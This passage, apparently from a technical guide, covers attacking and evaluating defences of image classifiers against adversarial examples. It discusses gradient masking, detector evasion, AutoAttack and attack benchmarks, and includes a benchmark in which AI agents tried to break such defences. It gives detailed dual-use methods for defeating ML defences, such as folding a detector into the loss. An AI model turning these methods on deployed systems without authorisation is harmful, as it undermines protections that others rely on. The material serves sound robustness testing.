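At T = 1 this is the usual softmax, and a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. For the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5), the probabilities are 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 at T = 1, but 0.337, 0.332 and 0.331 at T = 100. The defence has four steps:

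1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A handwritten 7 might get 80 percent for 7 and 20 percent for 1.
3. Train a second network on these probabilities instead of the original labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

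The second network was meant to overfit less and so have fewer blind spots. In the original MNIST tests, the saliency map attack succeeded 91 percent of the time at T = 1, 24 percent at T = 5 and 0.5 percent at T = 100.

### Why the gradients round to zero

Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 at any temperature. At T = 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. When the temperature returns to 1, these large logits enter the softmax undivided. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits and found a mean of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one, about 83 times as large.

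As the section on ZOO showed, multiplying the two-pixel classifier's logits by 100 makes class C's probability too small for single precision. Class B's probability is also too small, so the computer stores both as 0 and class A's as exactly 1. The gradient of the loss for A is then zero, and the fast gradient sign method returns the original image. A tester would record perfect robustness, although every adversarial example still fools the classifier.

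The result also depends on which loss the attack uses and how the program computes it. The cross-entropy loss for target C still has a slope of 800 with respect to the first pixel if the program computes the loss directly from the logits, but a program that computes the probabilities first takes the logarithm of zero.

### Restoring the gradients

An attacker who knows about the temperature can divide the logits by T before the softmax. In the two-pixel example, this restores the logits 2, 0.5 and 0 and the original gradient. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made this change and two smaller ones to the saliency map attack. Its success rate on a distilled MNIST network rose from 0.45 percent to 96.4 percent, and it changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86 percent of the time and changed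 45 pixels on average. They had tuned it for distilled networks, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

Dividing the logits does not make every attack work. The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The version of the saliency map attack that uses logits fails because it gives equal weight to changes in every class's logit. It rejects a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises a very unlikely class's logit by 15, and larger logits make this problem worse.

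The C and W attacks need no repair because their penalty is a difference between logits. Logits 100 times larger make its gradient 100 times larger, and the search for c compensates. On the two-pixel classifier, the smallest c that works falls from 1/16 to 1/1600. All three attacks succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. With a random target class, the mean distances were:

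| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". On MNIST, the distances rose by 12 to 25 percent, which fits that conclusion fairly well. But on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80 percent, so distillation seems to have made those attacks somewhat harder. The changes to the images were still tiny, since an L∞ distance of 0.023 is about six brightness levels out of 255.

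They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The success rate of the saliency map attack fell rapidly as the temperature rose, but the mean distance to the adversarial examples found by the L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). If a setting stops one attack but doesn't change the distance at which a stronger attack succeeds, it is probably interfering with the first attack's search.

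### Transfer with a larger margin

A tester can also avoid using the defended model's gradients by making adversarial examples on an undefended model and sending them to the defended one. Carlini and Wagner did this with different values of the margin κ. On MNIST, κ = 20 was enough for examples to transfer between ordinary networks, but transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one reached 100 percent only at κ = 40. A test that stopped at κ = 20 would have made distillation look partly effective.

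Carlini and Wagner recommend attacking any new defence directly and also testing whether adversarial examples made on an undefended model transfer to the defended one. A high transfer rate shows that the defence has failed. A low rate is harder to interpret, because examples often fail to transfer even between undefended models if their architectures differ, so the tester should first confirm that the examples transfer to an undefended copy of the defended network.

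Gradients can round to zero without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that two kinds of ballot-reading network often had zero gradients because they gave one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1. The networks looked robust until the researchers attacked them with a modified loss. Before running a long attack, a tester can compute the gradient for a few dozen images and count the zero entries.

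### Ten detectors that missed adapted attacks

Some defences try to detect adversarial examples and reject them instead of trying to classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, mainly with the C and W L2 attack. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but has to train a separate copy of it.

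Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than believed even when the attacker made no effort to evade them. When the attacks took the detector into account, none of the ten gave much protection. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The original tests of defences often used weak attacks. One detector reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier and catches 99 percent of examples from the fast gradient sign and saliency map attacks. Against the C and W attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 percent of examples and also rejected 28 percent of clean images. A detection rate is only useful alongside this false alarm rate, because a detector that rejected every image would catch every attack.

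Another detector relied on a quirk of MNIST. It uses principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Adversarial digits made more use of the last patterns than clean digits did. Those patterns consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST but which the attacks had brightened slightly. On CIFAR-10, there was no detectable difference between adversarial and clean images. A related defence keeps only the first 25 patterns before classifying, which made one simple network nearly three times as hard to attack. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate and more robust. A defended model should therefore be compared with the best undefended model, as well as with its own undefended version.

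### Adding the detector to the loss

To evade a detector, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more class. Let D(x) be the detector's score, which is positive when it flags an image. The combined classifier keeps the N original logits and adds one:

Z_(N+1) = (D(x) + 1) · max(Z_1, …, Z_N)

If D(x) is positive, the new class has the highest score, provided the highest original logit is positive. If D(x) is negative, the original label stands. The attacker then runs the Carlini and Wagner attack on all N + 1 scores, so any input classified as the target also evades the detector. The formula keeps the new score on roughly the same scale as the logits, so a single constant c can work throughout the search.

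Suppose the two-pixel classifier has a detector with D = 0.8 − x1 − x2, which flags any image whose pixels add up to less than 0.8. The detector accepts the original image, (0.5, 0.5). At the usual solution, (0.25, 0.5), D is 0.05 and the highest logit is 1, so the new class scores 1.05 and the detector flags the image. The adapted attack also brightens the second pixel and ends at (0.25, 0.55), where the new class only ties with the highest logit. This raises the L2 distance from 0.25 to about 0.255.

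The increases on real networks were also modest. One detector caught 98 percent of ordinary C and W examples on MNIST, but the adapted attack evaded it every time, and the mean distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. For the detector that reads inner layers, the distance rose from 0.169 to 0.227, and the changes were still invisible. The attacker didn't need the exact detector either. When Carlini and Wagner trained two copies on different halves of the data, examples made against one fooled the other 84 percent of the time, or 98 percent when the attack used a larger margin.

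Kernel density estimation was harder to evade on MNIST. It compares the values in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images from the same class and flags images that have few close neighbours. The adapted attack added a second penalty, which fell to zero once the image scored better than half the training images. It first found an ordinary adversarial example and then moved it until the detector accepted it. The mean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the changes. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even against the unadapted attack, because 80 percent of the adversarial examples scored better than the original images.

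Carlini and Wagner warn that attacking with the most obvious loss often makes a defence look much more robust than it is. If an adapted attack fails, the tester should try another loss before concluding that the defence is robust.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made during training, with their correct labels. In the version by Madry and colleagues, the developer solves:

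minimise over the weights: the average of [maximum over allowed δ of J(x + δ, y)]

The inner maximization is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images the attack finds. Madry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the inner attack. With a seven-step attack, each training update takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, could not disprove the robustness claims made for adversarial training. Their attacks left a CIFAR-10 model with 47 percent accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031, while ordinary models fall to about zero. The defence protects only against the kind of change used in training, so models trained only on L∞ examples gain little robustness under other distances.

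### Label leaking

Iterative attacks take a lot of computation, so Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step examples in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. When they made these examples with the fast gradient sign method, the trained models became more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, an effect they called label leaking.

It happens because the method uses the true label to compute the perturbation. For a linear model that separates 3s from 7s, the signs of the gradient depend only on the weights and the label, so every 3 receives the same pattern and every 7 receives that pattern with the signs flipped. A network trained on such images can learn to read the label from the pattern without getting any better at recognising digits.

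Aiming at the least likely class keeps the perturbation from leaking the true label, because the attack picks its target from the model's output and never uses that label. The perturbation can only contain information that was already in the model's prediction. If a model is more accurate under attack than on clean images, the tester has reason to rerun the test with an attack that doesn't use the true label.

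Training on one-step examples made models robust to one-step attacks but gave them little protection against iterative ones. One-step examples also transferred better than iterative ones in the earlier comparison between two copies of Inception v3. This may be because a one-step attack follows the broad direction of the gradient, which similar networks are likely to share. If so, one-step examples made on another model are a useful extra check on a defence, even though they are weaker in a direct attack.

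### Models that weaken one-step attacks

A network can reduce its loss on one-step examples during training in two ways. It can classify them correctly, or its gradients can change so that the one-step attack produces weaker examples. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that the second often happens. The loss surface develops small bends close to the training images, and the gradient there no longer points towards the changes that would do the most damage.

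For example, suppose that darkening one pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.01, and darkening it further has no effect. Brightening the pixel by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.01, but brightening it further raises the loss at a rate of 2. At the original image, following the gradient means darkening the pixel. With a budget of 0.1, this adds only 0.01 to the loss, while brightening the pixel by 0.1 would add 0.17. An attack that takes small repeated steps also gets stuck, because the gradient is zero once it reaches the flat part.

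A random first step can escape the bend. If the attacker first brightens the pixel by 0.02, the gradient there points towards brightening it further, and a step using the remaining budget of 0.08 reaches the better solution. Tramèr and colleagues added such a random step to the fast gradient sign method and found that it made the attack much stronger against these models. Examples computed on undefended models also fooled the defended models more often than one-step examples computed on the defended models themselves.

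The remedy was to generate some of the adversarial training examples on other, fixed models, so that the network being trained couldn't weaken them by changing its own gradients. The resulting ImageNet models resisted transferred examples well at first, but later black-box attacks considerably reduced their accuracy.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference, all claiming robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a kind of masking that follows from the design of the defence. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They list five warning signs:

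- **One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.** The iterative attack has probably become stuck. The comparison needs the same loss and target for both, since even on an undefended Inception v3, one step towards the least likely class did slightly better at ε = 2 than repeated steps away from the true class.
- **Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this result means that the gradients are at fault.
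- **Attacks with no limit don't always succeed.** An attacker who can change every pixel freely can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the attack missed.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **A larger budget doesn't increase success.** Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. One of the ballot-reading networks showed this sign as well.

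A model can pass all five checks and still have masked gradients, so the checks are more useful for finding a flawed test than for confirming that a test is sound.

The original results for thermometer encoding showed the second sign. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually does not change the code, so backpropagation provides no useful gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the defence kept 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack but only 67 percent on examples transferred from another model.

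To attack it, Athalye and colleagues computed the real code in the forward pass and used a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The straight-through estimator from the printing experiments is a special case of this technique. For defences that add randomness, they reused Expectation Over Transformation. The table gives the accuracy of four defended models in the original tests and under the new attacks:

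| Defence | Obstacle for the attack | Original tests | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Pixel codes that change in jumps | 80% | 30% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | Random steps without a gradient | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random rescaling and padding | A different random change each time | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | A very long chain of computation | 46% | 9% |

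At the budget in the first row, adversarial training alone kept about 50 percent accuracy, so adding thermometer encoding made the model easier to attack. The model's developers had trained it against an attack too weak to produce useful examples.

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random rescaling as a defence, dismissed an attack on all the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over a sample of them and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

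### ZOO as a check on the gradients

ZOO can reveal the second warning sign because it never uses backpropagation. If it succeeds where C and W fails, or finds clearly smaller changes on the same images, the tester should suspect that the white-box gradients are unreliable. The check is most sensitive on small images, where the two attacks normally perform alike. On Inception v3, masking would have to be severe before ZOO outperformed C and W.

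ZOO's failure to break a defence is much weaker evidence that the defence works, because several kinds of gradient masking also spoil ZOO's gradient estimates. With ten-level thermometer encoding, the model's output changes only when a pixel value crosses a multiple of 0.1. Two queries 0.0002 apart straddle one of these thresholds for about 0.2 percent of pixel values and give a slope of zero for the rest. Raising h, which is half the distance between the queries, from 0.0001 to 0.05 would make almost every pair straddle a threshold. On a distilled network, the target's probability may be rounded to zero, which also spoils the estimate, but a tester who owns the model can give ZOO the logits instead.

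A defence can also complicate testing by altering the returned scores. Javeri and colleagues tested their score-distorting defence against two adaptive attacks, including one that averages over repeated queries, and report that it resisted them better than two other defences of this kind. They acknowledge that their experiments don't prove why it did better. A tester who wants to measure the robustness of the classifier itself should run ZOO on its scores before the defence changes them.

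### Attacks designed for one defence

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. By 2020 most papers on defences included one. Still, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, whose developers had all tried adaptive attacks.

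They recommend keeping the attack simple and checking that a lower loss always means an image closer to success. An attack on a classifier with a detector can violate this rule if it just adds the two losses, because it may lower the total by making the classifier ever more confident in the wrong class while the detector's loss rises. Carlini and Wagner had avoided this in their attack on kernel density estimation by giving each penalty a floor, so that extra success on one could not make up for failure on the other.

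Running several attacks helps only if the tester combines their results image by image. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another on images 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 50 percent, but an attacker who can use both fools the model on images 1 to 8, which leaves 20 percent. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the combined figure. They also reject limiting attacks to, for example, a few thousand iterations, because a defence that only slows attacks hasn't made the model more robust.

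### Defences tested in 2025 and 2026

Several recent defences try to purify an image before classifying it, much as PixelDefend did. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to the image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise over many steps, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work by Kassis and colleagues showing that programs for these defences computed incorrect gradients through the long chain of steps. The same group released DiffBreak, a tool that computes them correctly. A tester can catch such errors by changing one pixel slightly and comparing the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts, while keeping the random draws fixed.

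The review also reports that gradient masking had inflated the measured robustness of TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. Li and colleagues traced this to certain training settings. A method that is sound in principle can produce a model with masked gradients, so each trained model needs to be checked separately.

Compression is another way to purify an image. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image with a neural network and classify the reconstruction. One of them, Hyperprior, showed classic gradient masking and was vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Models that produced more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. For these models, attacks with the true gradients were usually the strongest or close to it, which suggests that masking wasn't the main source of their robustness. But at a budget of 16/255, an attack that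 approximated the compression step in the backward pass sometimes did better than one with the true gradients, so some masking may remain at large budgets.

### AI agents as attackers

Building an adaptive attack takes an expert. Carlini, Rando and colleagues designed *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether an AI agent can do it alone. They collected 51 working implementations of real defences from 46 papers, and 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. For each defence, the agent receives the code and 1,000 images and has to return adversarial versions of the images within an L∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST or 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The researchers counted a defence as broken if the attack reduced its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

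In the March 2025 version, general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that works through four tasks: run the model, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack, and extend it to an iterative attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, the number of real defences that passed each stage was:

| Stage | Defences out of 51 |
|---|---|
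| Working model | 31 |
| Usable gradient | 22 |
| One-step attack | 13 |
| Iterative attack | 11 |

The agent never got the model running in the required form for twenty defences, often because the code for changing the input was complicated. Old software was a particular obstacle, and no language model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow. A low success rate therefore partly reflects trouble with research code and doesn't show that the unbroken defences are robust.

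Gradient masking also stopped the agent. In one case it replaced a missing gradient with a function it wrote that returned the sum of the pixel values. The program ran without errors, but the gradient was useless for finding adversarial examples. When following the gradient didn't lead to an adversarial example, the agent never correctly identified how to fix the problem.

The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports higher success rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the real defences and 79 percent of the simplified ones, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37 and 87 percent. These models date from 2025, and newer ones can probably break more. The researchers caution that breaking a defence in the benchmark doesn't settle whether the original method works, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings.

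## White-box attacks that find smaller changes or take less time

An adaptive attack needs a reliable search method, and the methods of 2016 are no longer the best available. A tester who has the model's weights can now start with these:

| Goal | Attack to run first | What it keeps from the older attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within a fixed L∞ or L2 budget | AutoAttack, a set of four attacks | Repeated steps inside a budget, and a loss built on the C and W difference of logits |
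| Smallest L2 change | Decoupled Direction and Norm | The goal of C and W, without the constant c |
| Smallest L∞ change | Auto-PGD, a part of AutoAttack, run at several budgets | Repeated sign steps |
| Smallest L0 change | σ-zero | Gradient descent on a loss plus a distance |

### Projected gradient descent with random starts

For an L∞ budget, projected gradient descent is the basic iterative method with a random start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack models and to train them. It runs as follows:

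1. Pick a random image within the budget.
2. Take a step that raises the loss for the true class.
3. Project the result, which means moving it to the nearest allowed image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then start again from another random image if the attack has failed.

Under L∞, the projection is the same clip that Kurakin and colleagues used. Under L2, it scales down the whole perturbation. With an L2 budget of 0.25, the perturbation (0.3, −0.4), of length 0.5, becomes (0.15, −0.2).

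The random start makes it worthwhile to repeat a failed attack, whereas the least-likely class attack returns the same image every time. If each start has a 10 percent chance of fooling the model on some image, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of 20 independent starts will fool it.

Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final images were about as far apart as random points within the allowed perturbation, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses, so a model that resists projected gradient descent should also resist other gradient-only attacks.

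Later tests mostly support the conjecture. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from the reported 47.04 percent to 44.04 percent, and their MNIST model's from 89.62 to 88.50 percent. But on other models, plain projected gradient descent missed far more adversarial examples. Croce and Hein blame its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. In AutoAttack, they made the step size adaptive and added a second loss.

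### An adaptive step size

Auto-PGD, the main component of AutoAttack, begins with a step of 2ε, large enough to carry a pixel value across its whole allowed range. It then reduces the step when progress stalls. In a run of 100 iterations, it reviews its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and it halves the step in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
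- The best loss hasn't improved since the last review, and the attack didn't halve the step then.

After each halving of the step size, the search resumes from the best image so far. The step can shrink to ε/64 by iteration 93, so the attack explores widely at first and makes fine adjustments later. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous movement. The tester only has to choose the number of iterations.

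Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of projected gradient descent on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. With cross-entropy loss, the models' average accuracy was 54.84 percent under the best fixed-step version and 54.00 percent under Auto-PGD. Switching to the C and W loss made a bigger difference, lowering the averages to 50.42 and 49.46 percent.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

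For an untargeted attack with true class y, the C and W loss, written so that the attacker maximises it, is Z_other − Z_y. It depends on the scale of the logits, and extreme scaling could in principle cause gradient masking. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR loss = −(Z_y − Z_other) / (Z_first − Z_third)

DLR stands for Difference of Logits Ratio. Like the C and W loss, it is positive only when the model misclassifies the image, but it has no margin κ. For the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5), with logits of 2, 0.5 and 0, the C and W loss is −1.5 and the DLR loss is −1.5/2 = −0.75. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes the C and W loss to −150 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.75.

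With Auto-PGD, the DLR loss reduced average accuracy to 48.53 percent, about a point lower than the C and W loss did. The DLR loss also failed less severely on individual models. It left accuracy at most 5 points higher than the C and W loss did, while the C and W loss left it up to 21 points higher than the DLR loss did.

Sign steps ignore the size of the gradient, so dividing the loss by a fixed number would not change the steps unless values were rounding to zero. The DLR loss's divisor changes with the image, which can alter a step's direction, sometimes for the worse. For example, brightening the first pixel of the two-pixel image by 0.01 raises the DLR loss from −0.75 to about −0.74, even though A's lead over both other classes grows. The loss rises because the gap between A and C grows by a larger percentage than the gap between A and B.

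### Nine targets instead of the least likely one

The least likely class is usually hard to reach, so testing only that target overstates robustness. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet tests, reaching the hardest of 100 random classes took an L2 change about seven times as large as an untargeted attack needed.

A tester can draw a random target for each image to learn how well targeted attacks work in general. To measure robust accuracy, a better method is to try several targets and count the image as broken if any of them works. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet.

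In Croce and Hein's comparison, nine targeted runs with the DLR loss reduced accuracy more than an untargeted attack with five random restarts on all but one of the non-MNIST models. The largest difference was 12.48 points. On MNIST, the untargeted attack did better on six of nine models.

The targeted loss needs a different divisor:

targeted DLR loss = −(Z_y − Z_t) / (Z_first − (Z_third + Z_fourth)/2)

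With the original divisor, the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero whenever the true class ranked first and the target third, as with class C in the two-pixel example. The new divisor requires at least four classes and the untargeted loss requires at least three, so neither works on a two-class model such as the ballot readers in the previous section.

### Four attacks that fail on different models

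AutoAttack combines these attacks and counts an image as broken if any one of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for nine targets
- FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, for nine targets
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses random search, with 5,000 queries

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack looks for the smallest change by treating the boundary between the true class and the target as locally flat. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also describes optional random restarts, which begin at half the distance from the original input to the best example so far. Carlini and Wagner's restarts used the full distance.

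The white-box attacks run for 100 iterations per target, or 1,900 per image. The full Carlini and Wagner search can run for up to 90,000.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of four models under each attack. All attacks used L∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and about 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
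| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

A tester who ran only cross-entropy on the third model would conclude that it was almost perfectly robust, even though every image could be attacked successfully. FAB had no effect on the fourth model. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable across all the models. It always left accuracy less than 12 points higher than the best single attack did, while the largest gaps for the other three attacks ranged from 59 to 89 points.

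Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. All but one had lower accuracy under the attack than their original papers reported, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

Models with random components need a modified version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step and leave out FAB, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can restore the correct label. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

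### Searching for a radius instead of a constant

C and W needs many runs to find how heavily to weight the loss against the distance. Decoupled Direction and Norm, which Rony proposed as a faster alternative, adjusts the distance directly. At each iteration, it takes a step whose length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, then rescales the perturbation to a chosen L2 length, or radius. It slightly reduces the radius for the next iteration if the model misclassifies the image, and slightly increases it otherwise.

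Suppose such an attack on the two-pixel classifier follows the logit gap between A and C, starts with a radius of 0.3 and changes it by 5 percent each time:

| Iteration | Radius | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | C |
| 2 | 0.285 | C |
| 3 | 0.271 | C |
| 4 | 0.257 | C |
| 5 | 0.244 | A |
| 6 | 0.257 | C |

After six iterations, the attack's change is within 3 percent of the smallest possible, 0.25. Smaller adjustments would bring it closer. The radius is also easier to set than c because it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the two-pixel logits by 100 changes the right c but leaves the right radius at 0.25.

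Rony reports an attack that finds L2 changes comparable in size to the best earlier results in far fewer iterations. It came first among untargeted attacks in the 2018 NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge.

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack extends the idea to the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), it starts with no limit on the change, then alternates between tightening the limit while the image remains adversarial and moving the perturbation towards misclassification within that limit. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) reports smaller changes and shorter running times than earlier attacks for L0, L1 and L∞, but only comparable results for L2.

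### Scoring attacks against the best known result

Researchers usually test a new attack on models and settings they choose themselves, so claims that it finds smaller changes or takes less time are hard to compare. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all untargeted, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models.

The benchmark allows 2,000 model calls per image and counts each forward pass and each backward pass as one call. Once an attack reaches the limit, the software returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish running without making further progress. The benchmark keeps the best adversarial example found, even if the attack would have returned a worse one. Fixed-budget attacks run at ten values of ε, chosen by doubling or halving and then by bisection, with about 100 steps at each.

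The score compares an attack with the smallest change that any attack found for each image. Suppose the best known distances for five images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08. The average is 0.038, which is also the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. Another attack finds 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.08 but fails on the fourth image. The failure counts as 0.08, the largest of the best known distances, so its average is 0.048. The score is the attack's saving relative to 0.08, divided by the best possible saving:

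(0.08 − 0.048) / (0.08 − 0.038) ≈ 76 percent

The best attacks on CIFAR-10 were σ-zero for L0 (98.4 percent), Decoupled Direction and Norm for L2 (92.9 percent), and targeted Auto-PGD for L∞ (97.6 percent). The same three led on ImageNet. None reached 100 percent, which is another reason to combine attacks.

The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues ranked third among L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, at 94.6 percent, when it was run with enough steps and a search over budgets. The Carlini and Wagner attack was among the five worst, at 62.5 percent.

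The L2 score of the Carlini and Wagner attack depends heavily on the library used. The table covers an undefended CIFAR-10 model and an adversarially trained one. The success rates and call counts are for the adversarially trained model.

| Attack and library | Score, undefended | Score, trained | Success rate | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled Direction and Norm, Foolbox | 98.0 | 96.6 | 100% | 999 and 999 |
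| Fast Minimum-Norm, AdvLib | 97.5 | 96.4 | 100% | 999 and 999 |
| C and W, CleverHans | 95.5 | 95.5 | 99.2% | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| C and W, Foolbox | 95.8 | 94.4 | 100% | 771 and 771 |
| C and W, AdvLib | 96.0 | 94.4 | 99.9% | 801 and 799 |
| C and W, Torchattacks | 65.3 | 84.4 | 72.9% | 553 and 553 |
| C and W, ART | 84.8 | 68.8 | 61.2% | 476 and 1,523 |

The three best versions of C and W are close to the newer attacks on these two models. They do worse on the others. The best version averages only about 82 percent over all five CIFAR-10 models.

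For these scores, Cinà and colleagues had to shorten C and W's usual search to about 1 percent of the 180,000 calls it can take. The results are good evidence that newer attacks make better use of 2,000 calls, but they don't show how C and W would compare at full length.

Scores can also be misleading for attacks that often fail. A Torchattacks version of Auto-PGD scored 70.9 percent on the adversarially trained model under L2, even though it made one forward pass and computed no gradients. By the formula, an attack that changes nothing should score zero. The Torchattacks version's success rate of 7.6 percent, which probably includes only images the model already misclassified, is a much better measure of its performance.

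### One attack, several results

Some of the gaps between libraries have simple causes. One implementation of C and W computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. The pass counts in the table suggest ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) uses this version. The fixed c in Torchattacks may be too large for the undefended model, where every attack succeeded but made larger changes than necessary, and too small for the trained one.

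Auto-PGD's score varies even more. For L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, it was 90.9 percent with the original code and about 26 percent with ART. The ART version uses five random starts by default instead of one, so it runs out of calls before it can try smaller budgets. This setting is inefficient under the call limit, though not wrong in itself. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, credit the 90.9 percent to AdvLib, but the detailed results in the original paper list a lower score for AdvLib.

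The original code isn't always the best version of an attack. On ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2 percent for L2 and 39.1 percent for L∞, while the AdvLib version scored 95.9 and 97 percent. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and the AdvLib version used the DLR loss.

The highest-ranked implementations usually came from AdvLib, Foolbox or the attack's own developers. Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, and none uses a fixed step size, whereas C and W uses Adam with a fixed learning rate. A tester who reports an attack by name should therefore also report the library, its version, the loss and the number of restarts.

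### The RobustBench leaderboards

Testers can compare a model with published defences on the *RobustBench* leaderboards, which test image classifiers with AutoAttack. RobustBench has separate rankings for L∞ attacks, L2 attacks and common corruptions such as blur. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) still described it as the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

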